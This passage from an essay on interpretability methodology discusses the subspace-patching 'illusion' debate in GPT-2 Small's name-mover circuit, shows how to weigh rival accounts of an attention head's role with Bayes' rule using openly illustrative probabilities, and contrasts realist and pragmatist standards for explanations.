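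The two groups disagree more about the word "illusion" than about the evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and they too conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about the position. They reject the label because they think it is normal for networks to represent things with directions that have a disconnected part.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, through which everything at a token position must pass, and checking more than the final answer. They confirmed that the heads thought to supply the position information write to their residual stream direction. This direction also closely matches the one the name movers' attention is most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. These checks support a claim about what the direction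 does far better than the 140.7% does alone.

### Weighing rival accounts with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine results like these. For two accounts, it multiplies the odds before the experiment by how much more probable the result is under one account than under the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{copying} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{position} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{copying})}{P(\text{position})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{copying})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{position})}$$

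Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a head copies the right name and that it passes on the position of the repeated name. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Result | Probability if it copies names | Probability if it passes on the position | Odds for copying | Probability of copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | | | 1 | 0.50 |
| Ablation lowers the score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 0.53 |
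| Patching in a different name raises that name | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.91 |

The ablation barely changes the odds of copying because both accounts predicted the drop, however large or statistically certain it is. The name patch multiplies those odds by nine. If the new name had not risen, the odds would have fallen to 0.125 and the probability of copying to 0.11, so the experiment was worth running whatever the result.

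Multiplying ratios like this is correct only if the second pair of probabilities takes the first result into account. Repeating the name patch on 500 similar sentences doesn't multiply the odds by nine 500 times. If the head passes on the position but something odd about the template makes the new name rise anyway, the new name will probably rise in all 500, so a different kind of experiment would add more evidence than the repeats.

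The probabilities have to come from somewhere, and there are a few options:

- **Heads whose roles other experiments have established.** The researcher runs the same patch on them and counts how often each kind of head gives the result. GPT-2 Small has only three original name movers and four heads that pass on the position, so the estimates would be very rough.
- **Transformers compiled from known programs.** These can supply as many heads with known roles as necessary, but their components interact much less than those in trained networks.
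- **Judgement.** The researcher writes down the probabilities before the experiment, then checks how much the conclusion depends on them. If the 0.1 should really be 0.3, the final odds are 3.4 and the probability of copying is 0.77.

The smaller probability usually affects the odds most. Changing the 0.9 for copying to 0.8 would hardly lower the odds, but tripling the 0.1 would cut them to a third.

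The final 0.91 also depends on one of the two accounts being right. Suppose a third account, that the head copies any word it attends to, predicts both results with probability 0.9. If all three start with equal probability, copying names ends up at 0.48, copying any word at 0.48 and passing on the position at 0.05. The odds between the two original accounts are still about 10 to 1, so "ten times as probable as the position account" is a safer conclusion than "91% probable". To separate the two copying accounts, the researcher would need a different test, such as a prompt whose right completion is a place.

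*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this approach in general terms, without numbers. It observes that the probability stays spread over accounts that the evidence can't distinguish, and that researchers could choose the next experiment to reduce the uncertainty as much as possible. They could also reserve some probability for "none of these", but it's hard to say how likely any result would be under an unspecified account.

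### Does one account have to be right?

On the realist view, a network runs one particular algorithm, and the aim is to find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours a pragmatic view, which judges explanations by whether they help people predict and control the network. It doesn't require realists to give up their view, but argues that they need evidence that singles out the true algorithm, which the usual tests often don't provide.

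In their study of small networks, Méloux and colleagues add that even physics doesn't always meet this standard, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers who want a unique explanation use stricter criteria, such as accounting for every state of the network and justifying whatever the explanation leaves out. These criteria would exclude "A only" in the two-pathway example.

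A realist might also identify the right algorithm but be wrong about what each head does. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. An account of what a group of heads computes could therefore hold up better than an account of each head.

Pragmatists can avoid much, but not all, of this argument. Joshi and colleagues describe a proposal by Nanda and others to judge interpretability by success on practical test tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail at the real goal. For example, classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features have passed their tests and then failed on different data.

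Méloux and colleagues think that stating the purpose of an explanation resolves the dispute over subspace patching, since the learned directions still help to predict and change behaviour. That works for someone who only wants to shift the model towards the wrong name, because they can use the MLP direction. But someone who replaces the whole MLP's activations to change the position will find that the model becomes slightly *more* confident in the right name. Similarly, "A is the circuit" correctly predicts every ordinary run of the two-pathway network, but someone who removes A to switch the behaviour off will find that B keeps it going.
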